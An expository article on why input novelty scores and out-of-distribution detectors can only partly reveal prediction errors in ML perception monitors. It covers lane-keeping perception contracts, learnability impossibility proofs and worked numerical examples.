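# Theoretical limits on what input novelty can reveal about prediction error

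## Novelty scores, prediction errors and the ways they can disagree

A novelty score measures how much an input to a machine-learning model differs from the model's training data. Engineers build such scores into safety monitors, which run alongside a learned perception system and trigger a fallback, such as braking, when the system's output looks unsafe. A monitor should catch wrong predictions, and the novelty score serves as a proxy for error on the assumption that a model does well on inputs like those it learned from and badly on others. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, warn that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous. Proofs can partly establish how badly the assumption fails and what conditions would make it hold.

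### A safety proof with an unmeasured term

Consider a car that keeps its lane by camera. In the system that Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, analysed, a neural network called LaneNet receives a colour image of 512 by 256 pixels and marks the pixels that belong to lane lines. A curve-fitting step turns the marked pixels into a polynomial for each lane, and a change of perspective to a bird's-eye view yields two numbers: the car's lateral offset d from the lane centre, and the angle ψ between its heading and the lane's. The controller then computes the steering angle

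δ = ψ + arctan(K·d / v),

where v is the forward speed and K a constant that governs how sharply the car steers back, and it cuts δ off at the steering limit. Everything downstream of the network is textbook control engineering. If d and ψ were exact, standard tools could prove that the car stays in its lane.

They are not exact, so the proof needs a bound on how wrong they may be, and a perception contract supplies one. Write x for the true state of the car, e for the environment (light, rain, road surface) and h(x, e) for the estimate that perception delivers. The contract M assigns to each true state a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions on a region R of safe states:

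- Conformance: for every state x in R and every environment in a stated range, h(x, e) lies in M(x).
- Correctness: for every state x in R, the controller's response to any estimate in M(x) keeps the next state in R.

Safety then follows by induction over time steps. The car starts in R, and at each step conformance puts the estimate inside M(x) and correctness puts the next state inside R. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) contains a proof of this kind for automated landing. Suppose the contract for the lane-keeping car tolerates an error of 20 centimetres in d. From here on, a prediction error is an estimate that misses the true offset by more than that or, for a classifier, a wrong class.

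Engineers can check correctness before the car drives, because it involves only the controller, the dynamics and the contract. Conformance is harder to check because the network has no specification and nobody has fully described the world it operates in. Hsieh and colleagues measure in simulation how often perception matches their abstraction (an earlier form of the contract), without trying to prove conformance. They report matches above 90% in some conditions and a poor fit in certain parts of the state space.

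On the road, a monitor cannot check whether the estimate of d is within 20 centimetres of the truth, because it does not have the true d. Miao and colleagues make this point and propose running the contract backwards. Given an estimate y, they compute the set of all states that could have produced it under the contract and let the controller act on the riskiest one. The correction preserved safety in 33 of 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had previously ended in safety violations. They attribute the other 12 failures to backward sets that were learned from data and did not fully conform. If perception violates its contract, the true state may lie outside the computed set, and the monitor cannot detect this.

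At runtime, a monitor has access only to the current image, the training images, and the network's internal activity and output, so it must compute any judgment about the error from these.

### Distributions, scores and learnability

The training distribution p(x) describes which inputs the training data could contain and how often. Inputs from it are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses OOD more narrowly, only for inputs whose true class is missing from the training data. The labelling rule p(y|x) is the distribution of the true label for a given input. It is a distribution because an image may not determine the label. For example, two cars ten centimetres apart on a road with worn paint may photograph the same grey surface, even though their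 positions differ. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) treats the familiar assumption of one certain label per input as the special case in which this distribution is concentrated at a single point.

The support of a distribution is the region of input space in which it can produce inputs. More exactly, a point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of it has positive probability. The training distribution determines a labelling rule only on its support. Chen and Xia show that if a new distribution extends beyond the training support, the average of the training labelling rule over the new inputs is arbitrary. For example, if no training image could contain snow, the training distribution does not determine the correct offset for a snowy image, even though one exists.

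A monitor needs to distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the labelling rule stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a cat-and-dog classifier that is trained on photographs and is then given cartoons. Under concept shift, the labelling rule itself changes. For example, if a mechanic remounts the car's camera ten centimetres to the left, the controller still steers until the image looks centred. The images are therefore almost exactly the ones it has always received, but each now corresponds to an offset that differs by ten centimetres. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that in such cases the inputs have the same distribution before and after the change.

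Real shifts usually combine harder or newer inputs with a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) studied a model that predicts employment from census data. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Their method estimates how much of such a drop comes from each cause. It can measure the effect of the changed relation only on inputs that both places share, and it needs labels from the new place, which a car in traffic does not have.

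A novelty score compares an input with the training inputs and uses no labels. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes two typical constructions: the negative logarithm of an estimated density p(x), and the error left after a model compresses and reconstructs the input. A confidence score comes from a model that learned from labels, and it should be high where the prediction is likely to be right. The best-known example is the maximum softmax probability, the probability that a classifier assigns to its top class. Distances in feature space also compare an input with the training inputs, but they use the network's internal representations, which labels have shaped. *CORE* (2026) describes their aim as measuring membership of the training distribution.

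Researchers have long used the same score to detect both prediction errors and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks, 2016) treats these as two related problems and uses the maximum softmax probability for each. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) objects that uncertainty about which known label to assign differs from uncertainty about where the input came from. For example, a photograph that could show either a cat or a dog has an uncertain label even though it is a perfectly ordinary input.

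Researchers usually summarize a score's quality with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then used a feature distance to pick out dogs, the AUROC was 0.537. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. Even a score with a high AUROC can be hard to use in practice, because a monitor needs one fixed threshold. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) found that thresholds set by a common automatic method rejected every input in 116 of 864 experiments.

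The proofs repeatedly use two terms from learning theory, "risk" and "learnable". Risk is average loss. A problem is learnable over a family of distributions if some algorithm, given enough training data, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable risk for every distribution in the family. Learnability over a wider family is a stronger claim.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of yes-or-no rules can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is enough for learnability in ordinary classification, but Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that it is not enough for OOD detection.

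### Four cases and ten thousand images

An input is familiar or novel, and the prediction on it is right or wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) drew attention to two combinations that a novelty monitor handles badly: novel inputs that the model gets right and familiar inputs that it gets wrong. Invented counts for 10,000 camera images illustrate the problem.

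| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | 9,310 | 190 | 9,500 |
| Novel input | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,610 | 390 | 10,000 |

Novelty is informative here, since the car's network errs on 40% of novel images and 2% of familiar ones. But even a perfect novelty monitor, which flags all 500 novel images and nothing else, would catch only 200 of the 390 errors (51%), and 300 of its 500 alarms (60%) would be false. The other 190 errors are on familiar images, so a better novelty detector could not catch them.

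The same arithmetic shows how a benchmark could mislead. The monitor's AUROC is 1 for detecting novelty but about 0.74 for detecting errors, because most pairs of one error and one correct prediction are either in the right order or tied.

The share of errors the monitor catches also depends on how often novelty occurs. If both error rates stay the same but the number of novel images falls from 500 to 50, the monitor catches 20 of 219 errors, about 9%. If the number rises to 5,000, as it might in a week of fog, the monitor catches 2,000 of 2,100 errors, about 95%. Results from a test in fog would therefore greatly overstate the share of errors the monitor catches in clear weather.

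A graded novelty score could still be more useful than the flawless detector, which outputs only yes or no, because it also ranks the 9,500 familiar images among themselves. If the 190 errors cluster among the less typical of those images, a lower threshold would catch some of them with a tolerable number of false alarms. Whether they cluster there depends on what causes them.

Guérin and colleagues ran the flawless-detector calculation on real classifiers, using three image datasets and two network architectures. They paired each ordinary test set with nine sets of OOD images and simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true ID or OOD status of every image. When the OOD images came from unseen classes, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. It was lower still for covariate shifts such as blur, and for adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make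 the model fail. These shares are much higher than 51%, but each test included a whole set of OOD images, presumably far more novelty than most drives offer.

Their results also show that the cell for inputs that are both novel and correctly classified can be empty. A classifier without "frog" among its possible answers is wrong about every frog, so when the novel inputs come from unseen classes, every input that a perfect novelty detector flags is misclassified. Under covariate shift, however, some novel inputs are classified correctly. One of their networks classified 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly, 80.4% after a moderate change in brightness and 37.9% after a severe one. They say that the degree of change at which images become "novel" is a matter of choice.

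### Three questions and what could settle them

The hope that a novelty score will reveal errors bundles together three questions, and proofs exist on each of them.

The arithmetic above was based on a novelty detector that always puts an image in the correct row of the table. A real detector has to learn the boundary between familiar and novel inputs from training inputs alone.

Novelty implies error in some cases but not in others. In the invented car example, the predictions for 300 novel images were correct, but novelty can imply error when inputs come from unseen classes. Which case holds depends on how the labelling rule continues outside the training support and on whether the predictor happens to continue the same way.

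Whether familiarity implies correctness is the question that bears most directly on safety, because the 190 errors on familiar inputs are the ones that reach the controller without a warning.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The network that had never seen a dog was certain to be wrong about every novel image, but a feature distance could barely separate those images from the familiar ones.

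An impossibility proof typically shows that every algorithm fails on some distribution in a given family. A guarantee for the whole family would therefore need a further assumption, but the proof does not establish whether a car will ever encounter the distribution on which its algorithm fails. Garov and Chaudhuri, who prove several impossibility results themselves, think it plausible that practical detectors succeed because real data have good properties that the worst case lacks.

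A guarantee under assumptions covers every distribution that satisfies them, including untested ones. The lane-keeping proof is of this type, and its guarantee applies only when its conformance assumption holds. The difficulty with any such guarantee is that users may be unable to check the assumption without labels while the system runs.

Experiments measure how often particular networks fail on particular data. The results with simulated perfect detectors refute the claim that perfect OOD detection would always make a classifier safe, since one counterexample is enough. But an engineer cannot use these results to predict what share of a car's errors will occur on familiar roads, because that share depends on the car, its camera and its routes.

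## Proofs that shifted inputs cannot be detected without assumptions

In a 2022 conference paper and a longer 2024 article, Fang and colleagues asked when an algorithm trained only on familiar inputs can learn to detect novel ones, and found that in many cases it cannot. In 2025, Garov and Chaudhuri gave a stronger impossibility proof and a longer list of exceptions.

### The learning problem

An algorithm receives n labelled examples from an ID distribution and returns a rule. The rule assigns each input either to one of the K training classes or to class K + 1, which stands for "OOD". At test time, a share α of the inputs comes from an OOD distribution and the rest from the ID distribution. The algorithm gets no OOD examples and no information about α.

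Write R_in for the rule's average loss on ID inputs and R_out for its average loss on OOD inputs. If every mistake costs 1, R_out is simply the share of OOD inputs that the rule fails to flag. The total risk is

R = (1 − α)·R_in + α·R_out.

A detector for only one kind of novelty would be of little use in practice, so Fang and colleagues fix a family of pairs, each made up of an ID distribution and an OOD distribution. They also fix a class of permitted rules, such as all those a given network architecture can express. They call OOD detection learnable if a single algorithm approaches the best permitted rule for every pair and every α, at the same rate for all of them.

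Their OOD inputs belong to classes missing from the training data, whereas the lane-keeping car outputs an offset and encounters fog. The impossibility results for detection still apply to the car. The unseen class matters only because its inputs should be flagged, and if K is 1 the class labels no longer matter, which leaves two distributions over inputs and a rule that accepts or rejects each input. Garov and Chaudhuri work mainly in this simpler setting. But a missed detection means something different for the car, because an unflagged foggy image may still yield an offset within the car's 20-centimetre tolerance.

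### Why overlap defeats every algorithm

Because the training data contain no information about α, the algorithm returns the same rule whether novelty is rare or common. That rule has to be nearly the best possible on ID inputs and nearly the best possible on OOD inputs at once. Fang and colleagues turn this into what they call the linear condition. For every pair in the family and every α,

min R = (1 − α)·min R_in + α·min R_out,

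where each minimum (strictly, each infimum) runs over the permitted rules. The left side can never be smaller than the right, since on the right a different rule may supply each minimum. The two sides are equal only if some single rule comes arbitrarily close to both minima. If the condition fails for one pair in the family, OOD detection is not learnable over that family.

The condition fails when the two distributions overlap. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and OOD inputs are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5. A rule that accepts everything has R_in = 0, and a rule that rejects everything has R_out = 0, so the right side of the condition is 0. But half of each distribution lies between 0.5 and 1. In an equal mixture, half of all test inputs therefore fall in that range. ID and OOD inputs are equally common at every point there, so any rule misclassifies half of the inputs in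 the range. The best possible risk is therefore 0.25.

Even someone who knew both distributions exactly could not get a risk below 0.25 in the equal mixture. Learning fails for a separate reason, which appears when α varies. If 10% of the inputs are OOD, the best rule accepts the whole overlap. If 90% are OOD, the best rule rejects it. The risk is 0.05 in both cases. An algorithm without access to α must accept the same fraction s of the overlap in both cases, so its risk exceeds the best by 0.4·(1 − s) in the first case and by 0.4·s in the second. At least one of these is 0.2 or more, and extra training examples do not reduce it. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that this argument no longer applies if the algorithm is given α in advance, and that detection is then learnable for some families with overlap.

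Fang and colleagues use the linear condition to prove their broadest theorem: over the family of all pairs, OOD detection is not learnable for any class of rules that contains at least two different ways of accepting and rejecting inputs. Ordinary classification, by contrast, is learnable if the VC dimension is finite.

Replacing the fixed rule with a graded score does not avoid the problem, even though the AUROC does not depend on α. Fang and colleagues prove a parallel theorem for that case, in which the obstacle is that the OOD distribution is unknown. Suppose the ID inputs are still uniform from 0 to 1, and novel inputs are uniform on either the lower half or the upper half of that interval. Against lower-half novelty, the best score ranks low numbers as more novel and reaches an AUROC of 0.75. Against upper-half novelty, the best score does the reverse and also reaches 0.75. The training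 data are the same in both cases, so an algorithm has to choose one score for both. For any score, the average of the two AUROCs equals its AUROC against an even blend of both kinds of novelty. That blend is identical to the ID distribution, so the average is exactly 0.5, and any gain against one kind of novelty is matched by an equal loss against the other.

The general theorem assumes only that two of the permitted scores rank some two inputs in opposite orders. Under that assumption, AUROC learnability fails over the family of all pairs.

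### Disjoint supports are not enough

Overlapping ID and OOD distributions may seem an unfair test, because an input that both produce equally often is neither clearly familiar nor clearly novel. If their supports share no points, each pair of distributions has a perfect rule, which is to accept exactly the inputs in the ID support, and the only difficulty is finding that rule.

Fang and colleagues prove that algorithms can still fail. Their theorem applies to a class of rules that has finite VC dimension, contains a rule to reject any given input, and sets no finite limit on how many inputs a rule may accept. Fully connected neural networks on an infinite input space meet these requirements. A similar theorem holds for the AUROC.

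That proof depends on the limited expressiveness of a class with finite VC dimension, so a richer class might do better. Garov and Chaudhuri rule this out by proving that detection is impossible when the only assumption is that the supports are disjoint, even if the algorithm can return any rule, is given α, and can draw as many training examples as it needs before stopping.

Their argument starts with ID inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1. Any algorithm almost always stops within some number M of examples. For any point y in the interval, we can change the ID distribution slightly by cutting out a tiny gap of width w around y and moving the freed probability to an isolated point elsewhere. If the OOD distribution is the single point y, the two supports are disjoint. But M examples from the original distribution all miss the gap with probability (1 − w)^M, which is close to 1 for small w, so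 the algorithm almost always returns the same rule as before.

Suppose that the algorithm's expected risk is at most λ on every pair. On the pair with the gap, accepting y means missing every OOD input, at a cost of α. The algorithm can therefore accept y with probability at most λ/α, give or take terms that vanish as the gap shrinks. The same holds for every y in the interval, so on average the rule accepts at most a fraction λ/α of the interval. On the original distribution, where the whole interval is familiar, it then wrongly rejects at least 1 − λ/α of the ID inputs. This gives

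λ ≥ (1 − α)·(1 − λ/α), and hence λ ≥ α(1 − α).

If half of the inputs are OOD, the floor on risk is 0.25. The floor is more informative when OOD inputs are rare. If 5% of inputs are OOD, it is 0.0475, while a monitor that never raises an alarm has a risk of 0.05. So on the worst pair in the family, even the best detector reduces risk by at most a twentieth compared with having no detector.

Garov and Chaudhuri used the same construction to refute a conjecture from Fang and colleagues' 2022 paper. The conjecture was that OOD detection is learnable whenever the class of rules is learnable in ordinary classification and, for each pair of ID and OOD distributions, some rule in the class is nearly optimal on both together. Garov and Chaudhuri took the class of rules that accept all of an interval except one point. No such rule rejects two points of the interval, so the VC dimension is only 1 and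 ordinary learning is easy. OOD detection is still impossible, because a finite sample from the interval is not enough to identify the missing point.

### Finite image spaces and finite lists of distributions

Digital images are finite in number, so in theory OOD detection can be learnable for them. Fang and colleagues prove that a large enough fully connected network makes OOD detection learnable when the supports are disjoint and there are finitely many possible inputs. The result also covers detectors that threshold the maximum softmax probability or one of two related scores. For these networks, a finite input space is both necessary and sufficient for learnability.

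For the case of a single training class, Fang and colleagues show that a "large enough" set of rules must contain every possible way of accepting and rejecting inputs, except perhaps the rule that rejects everything. Specifying one rule from that set takes about as many bits as there are possible inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are 256^3072 such images, or about 10^7398, and no network will ever have that many bits of parameters.

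The amount of training data is just as far out of reach, as the no-free-lunch theorem of Garov and Chaudhuri makes clear. Take 3N possible inputs. Choose 2N of them at random, let the ID distribution produce these with equal probability, and let the OOD distribution produce the other N. An algorithm with N training examples has met at most N of the familiar inputs. At least N familiar inputs remain that it has not met, along with all N novel ones, and nothing in the training data distinguishes the two groups. Accepting all of the unmet inputs costs α, because every OOD input gets through. Rejecting them all costs at least (1 − α)/2, because at least half of the ID inputs go with them. No compromise beats the cheaper option on average, so for every algorithm there is a pair on which the expected risk is at least

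min(α, (1 − α)/2).

Garov and Chaudhuri use this to show that uniform learning fails for any family that allows such a choice for arbitrarily large N, provided that the family lets probability move freely within the supports. The positive theorem can still be true because a finite image space limits N. But for 32-by-32 images that limit is roughly 4 × 10^7397 training examples, and the floor applies to any smaller training set. Learnability in the limit therefore gives no guarantee for a detector trained on a million images.

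In another positive theorem, Fang and colleagues assume a finite list of possible ID distributions instead of a finite set of inputs. Their compatibility condition requires that, for each ID distribution on the list and any positive tolerance, one permitted rule comes within that tolerance of the lowest R_in and of the lowest R_out for every OOD distribution that the family pairs with it. On a bounded input space, this condition is necessary and sufficient for learnability, and the excess risk shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. Intuitively, with enough data the learner can identify the true distribution on the list, and the condition ensures that a suitable rule for it exists.

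They justify the list by noting that researchers only ever have finitely many datasets, such as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. This reason is weaker than it looks, because a dataset is a sample that infinitely many distributions could have produced, including the intact interval and all of its versions with a tiny gap. The theorem helps only someone who can write down the list before training.

They also prove learnability for a family in which the inputs, ID and OOD together, fill a known region of finite size at a density that is nowhere too high or too low. The permitted rules must include a perfect one for each pair, and the class must have a finite Natarajan dimension, the counterpart of the VC dimension for more than two classes. The assumption about the inputs helps a great deal, because if novel inputs can only come from the known region and must fill whatever part of it the familiar inputs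 leave empty, then an empty patch in the training data is good evidence of novelty.

The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) treats the basic impossibility as settled and describes the theory as adding explicit assumptions to make the problem tractable. It says that detection of every possible OOD input cannot be guaranteed. A monitor that rejects everything would detect them all, so the precise result is that no monitor can guarantee this while still accepting familiar inputs.

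### Assumptions that restore learnability

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two meanings of "learnable". Under uniform learnability, which Fang and colleagues study, one can state in advance a number of training examples that suffices for every pair in the family. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm draws examples until it has enough. It is certain to stop eventually, but the number it needs depends on the unknown ID distribution and may have no upper limit across the family. A non-uniform guarantee is therefore more useful to a company that can keep sending cars out to collect images than to someone with a fixed dataset.

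Their positive results use one general procedure. It checks every pair in the family that could have produced the training examples, and accepts a new input only if none of those pairs could produce it as an OOD input. It therefore never accepts an OOD input. How many familiar inputs it accepts depends on how many pairs the assumptions exclude. If disjoint supports are the only assumption, any input outside the training set might be OOD, so the procedure accepts only the training examples. Their results for inputs in n-dimensional space are as follows.

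| Assumption about every pair | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the ID support has a known maximum diameter; otherwise no |
| Disjoint supports, and an ID or OOD density that is Hölder continuous with known constants | Yes | Yes, if the ID support has a known maximum diameter; otherwise no |
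| Disjoint supports and a convex ID support | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| Disjoint supports, a convex ID support and an ID density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions, even if the ID support has a known maximum diameter |

**A known gap.** If the supports are more than τ apart, no OOD input lies within τ of a training example. The algorithm can therefore draw a ball of radius τ around each training example and accept everything inside the balls. Its only mistakes are familiar inputs that no ball covers yet. To count the examples it needs, Garov and Chaudhuri enclose the ID support, whose diameter is at most R, in a larger ball and cut that ball into small cubes with a diagonal of length τ. One training example in a cube is enough to cover the whole cube. There are fewer than M = (2√n·R/τ)^n cubes, and

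N = (M/ε)·log(M/ε)

examples keep the risk below ε, except with a probability of less than ε.

The bound M on the number of cubes has n as an exponent, so it becomes enormous in high dimensions. Let R be ten times τ and ε be 0.05. In two dimensions M is 800, and about 155,000 examples suffice. In ten dimensions M is about 10^18. For 32-by-32 colour images M is about 10^9353, far more than the number of different images that exist. Garov and Chaudhuri describe the sample size as polynomial, which is right for a fixed dimension. The formula gives a sufficient number, so fewer examples may be enough, especially if the images lie close to a surface of much lower dimension, but the theorem does not guarantee this. If τ is too large, the balls include OOD inputs, and halving it multiplies M by 2^n.

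Whether a gap exists depends on the kind of novelty. Garov and Chaudhuri expect one where ID and OOD images differ in content or style, or in the feature space of a well-trained network, and many practical detectors rely on some such separation. When such a gap exists, Fang and colleagues show that a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds in the limit on a bounded and closed input space, if the ID classes are learnable. They call this task far-OOD detection and give the example of telling handwritten digits from photographs. A gap is much less plausible for the car, because fog thickens gradually. If the training set includes a little mist, no distance separates the mistiest familiar image from the clearest novel one.

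**Smooth densities.** A density f is Hölder continuous with constants C and γ if |f(x) − f(y)| is at most C·|x − y|^γ for all x and y, so it cannot jump. If the OOD density has this property and the supports are disjoint, it is zero at every familiar input and at most C·r^γ at a distance r from one. A learner can therefore accept small regions around the training examples, because they contain very little OOD probability. In one dimension with C = 4 and γ = 1, an interval that reaches 0.05 to either side of a familiar point contains at most 1% of the OOD inputs. If the ID density has the property instead, familiar inputs must be sparse near any OOD input, and a learner can divide the space into cells and accept those that hold enough training examples. These two learners resemble common novelty scores, which use distances or estimated densities.

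This improves on the gap assumption because the supports may be arbitrarily close together. Fang and colleagues had left the theory of such near-OOD detection as an open question. However, it requires knowing C and γ beforehand. Training data cannot confirm a smoothness constant for the OOD density, since they contain no OOD inputs. They cannot fully confirm one for the ID density either, because a finite sample is always compatible with a density that has a narrow dip between two examples.

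**Convex supports.** If the ID support is convex, every point on the line segment between two ID inputs is also ID. The algorithm can then accept the convex hull of its training examples, the smallest convex region that contains them, without ever accepting an OOD input. This works well in one dimension. In two dimensions, Garov and Chaudhuri describe a disc with nearly all of its probability on the rim. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the rim only at its corners, so it misses nearly all of the ID inputs. Requiring the distribution to have a density rules this out, because the rim has no area and therefore no probability. But a density can still concentrate very close to the rim, so no fixed number of examples works for all such distributions. The convexity assumption is also doubtful for camera images, because averaging two road photographs gives a double exposure,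 which the car's camera does not produce.

All of these results concern rules that judge one input at a time, and they consider the worst pair in a family. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest relaxing both restrictions in future work. For instance, an algorithm could estimate α from a batch of unlabelled test inputs, and the average result over pairs might be more favourable than the worst case.

### Guarantees for Gaussian mixtures

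Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, assume much more about the data and obtain an explicit score in return. They suppose that the inputs of each of k classes, or their feature vectors inside a network, form a Gaussian cloud with its own centre, and that all the clouds have the same shape and size. If the classes are equally common, the ID density at a point is proportional to

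exp(−d₁²/2) + … + exp(−d_k²/2),

where d_i is the Mahalanobis distance to the centre of class i, a distance in units of the cloud's spread in each direction. Their score, GEM, is the logarithm of this sum. A threshold on GEM is therefore exactly a threshold on the ID density, which they define as the ideal detector. The word "ideal" needs some care. By a standard result in statistics, the best test between two known distributions compares their densities, so a threshold on the ID density alone is best only for certain OOD distributions, such as one that is flat over the region in question.

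To prove how well GEM separates ID from OOD inputs, Morteza and Li also assume that the OOD inputs form a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. They study D, the difference between the average of the sum above on ID inputs and its average on OOD inputs. As the OOD cloud moves away from all of the classes, the OOD average goes to zero. They also prove that D is at most half the sum of the distances between the OOD centre and the class centres. This upper limit shows that a nearby OOD cloud is hard to detect, but it does not guarantee that any cloud is easy to detect.

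More classes make matters worse in the arrangement that they analyse. The class centres lie at a distance r from the origin in mutually perpendicular directions, and the OOD cloud sits at the origin. Each class centre is then √2·r away from the others but only r away from the OOD centre. Their formula is

D = A(0) − A(r) + (k − 1)·(A(√2·r) − A(r)),

where A(g) is the average of exp(−d²/2) for a cloud whose centre is g away from the point of reference. A(g) falls as g grows, so every additional class lowers D. Carrying the calculation one step further shows how far this can go. For a Gaussian cloud A(g) is proportional to exp(−g²/4), and at r = 2 this makes D proportional to about 0.63 − 0.23·(k − 1). From four classes on D is negative, which means that the novel inputs in the middle have a higher average density than the familiar inputs themselves. An exact formula for the ID density does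 not prevent this.

Morteza and Li also tested GEM on trained networks, using two standard collections of small photographs as the familiar data and six other image sets as OOD data. They set each score's threshold to accept 95% of the familiar images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, GEM wrongly accepted 57.0% of the OOD images, compared with 73.6% for the earlier energy score. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, GEM did worse, accepting 37.2% compared with 33.0% for the energy score. A third score uses only the distance to the nearest class centre. Morteza and Li prove that this score does not match the assumed density, but it performed almost exactly as well as GEM on both collections, so an exact match evidently mattered little for these images.

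### What counts as a mistake

In the one-class versions of these theorems, a mistake means misjudging where an input came from. An example by Garov and Chaudhuri shows that minimizing such mistakes can conflict with making good predictions. Two training classes are equally common, and their inputs and the OOD inputs all have the same uniform distribution, so nothing about an input's source can be inferred from the input itself. Of the test inputs, 40% are OOD. The best novelty detector accepts everything, because each input is more likely to be familiar than novel. A classifier then has to guess between the two classes, and the combined system is wrong 70% of the time. Flagging every input as OOD would be wrong only 60% of the time, so the best detector followed by the best classifier is not the best system. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this conflict disappears under disjoint supports,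 and that the two tasks can then be learned separately.

Even in that example, the correct response to a novel input is to flag it. Under covariate shift, the predictor may still label a novel input correctly, and the theorems contain no term for this. In the example of the intervals from the beginning, half of the OOD inputs fall between 0.5 and 1, where no detector can tell them from ID inputs. The training data cover that range, so if the labelling rule has not changed, a predictor has the same error rate there on OOD inputs as on ID inputs. The OOD inputs between 1 and 1.5 are easy to flag once the ID support is known, but the training data do not determine their labels.

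## Why one score on one input misses some shifts

The algorithms in those proofs have to learn the ID distribution from examples. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) instead assumes that the detector's designer knows the ID distribution exactly. The detector still misses some shifts, because reducing one input to one number discards most of the information in that input.

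### Keeping the score and changing the inputs

Zhang and colleagues treat detection as a hypothesis test. Let P be the ID distribution and Q some other distribution. The null hypothesis is that a single input x came from P. The detector computes a score S(x), which may use full knowledge of P, and raises an alarm if the score falls in a rejection region, such as everything above a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when x comes from P. The detection rate, or power, is the probability of an alarm when x comes from Q.

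Their Proposition 1 applies to any score that discards information, meaning that, with positive probability, several inputs share the observed score. For every such score, there are distributions Q, different from P, on which the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate for every rejection region, so the detector does no better than flagging inputs at random at the same rate.

We can draw an input from P in two steps, first drawing a value of the score and then one of the inputs that share it. Suppose Q keeps the first step but changes the second. The score then has the same distribution under P and Q, and because the alarm depends only on the score, it is equally likely under both. For example, if the score is an input's probability under P, and P gives ten images the same probability, Q can put their combined probability on one of them without changing the distribution of the score.

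Practical scores satisfy the assumption because they compress thousands of pixel values into one number. A designer could in principle give every possible image its own score, but any gain against novelty in the lower half of P would still bring an equal loss against novelty in the upper half, and vice versa.

### An error rate of 100% with no change in the score

Suppose inputs have two coordinates and follow a standard normal distribution, and the score is the distance r from the centre. This score is a natural choice because the density falls as r grows. The probability that r exceeds t is exp(−t²/2), so flagging inputs with r above 2.45 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. At every distance, all directions are equally likely. The predictor is wrong inside a wedge that covers 1% of the angles, from 0 to 3.6 degrees, and right everywhere else.

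Now suppose every input keeps its distance from the centre, but its angle shrinks to a hundredth of its original value. Every input then falls in the wedge, and the predictor gets them all wrong. The labelling rule has not changed, so this is a covariate shift. We could instead move every input out of the wedge.

| Inputs | Error rate | Alarm rate | AUROC for detecting the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
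| Familiar | 1% | 5% | – |
| All moved into the wedge | 100% | 5% | 0.5 |
| All moved out of the wedge | 0% | 5% | 0.5 |

Even with infinitely many scores, one could not distinguish these three situations. The shifted inputs also stayed within the training support, since 1% of familiar inputs already fell in the wedge.

A score for the lane-keeping car could have the same weakness if it measured only how much an image differs from the average road image. A long shadow and a puddle might get the same score, although only the shadow changes the estimated offset by more than 20 centimetres.

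The wedge shift is tailored to the score, and Proposition 1 does not show how common such shifts are in practice. An engineer who knew about the wedge could flag the inputs inside it and catch every shifted input at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but that detector would miss a shift that changed only the distances. As Zhang and colleagues put it, every score trades off detecting some shifts against detecting others, so comparing scores means little until someone specifies the shifts of interest.

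Experiments with real images show this dependence too. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, tuned detectors on one set of outliers and tested them on another, in more than 10,000 experiments. The detectors looked considerably better when the tuning and test outliers came from the same set. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, cite a score that separated small photographs of objects from photographs of faces with an AUROC of 0.999. Enlarging the object photographs to match the faces had blurred them. Shrinking the faces instead lowered the AUROC to 0.502, so the score had apparently been detecting the blur.

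### Overlapping supports and a wrong density that works better

Proposition 2 of Zhang and colleagues is slightly too strong. It states that no test can separate P from Q without error if Q produces inputs in the support of P with positive probability. In one of their examples, P is the two-dimensional normal distribution and Q comes from moving each point onto the diagonal line through the centre. The line lies in the support of P but has probability zero under P, so a test that rejects exactly the points on the line would make no mistakes. The proposition holds if P and Q have densities that are both positive on a region of positive area or volume.

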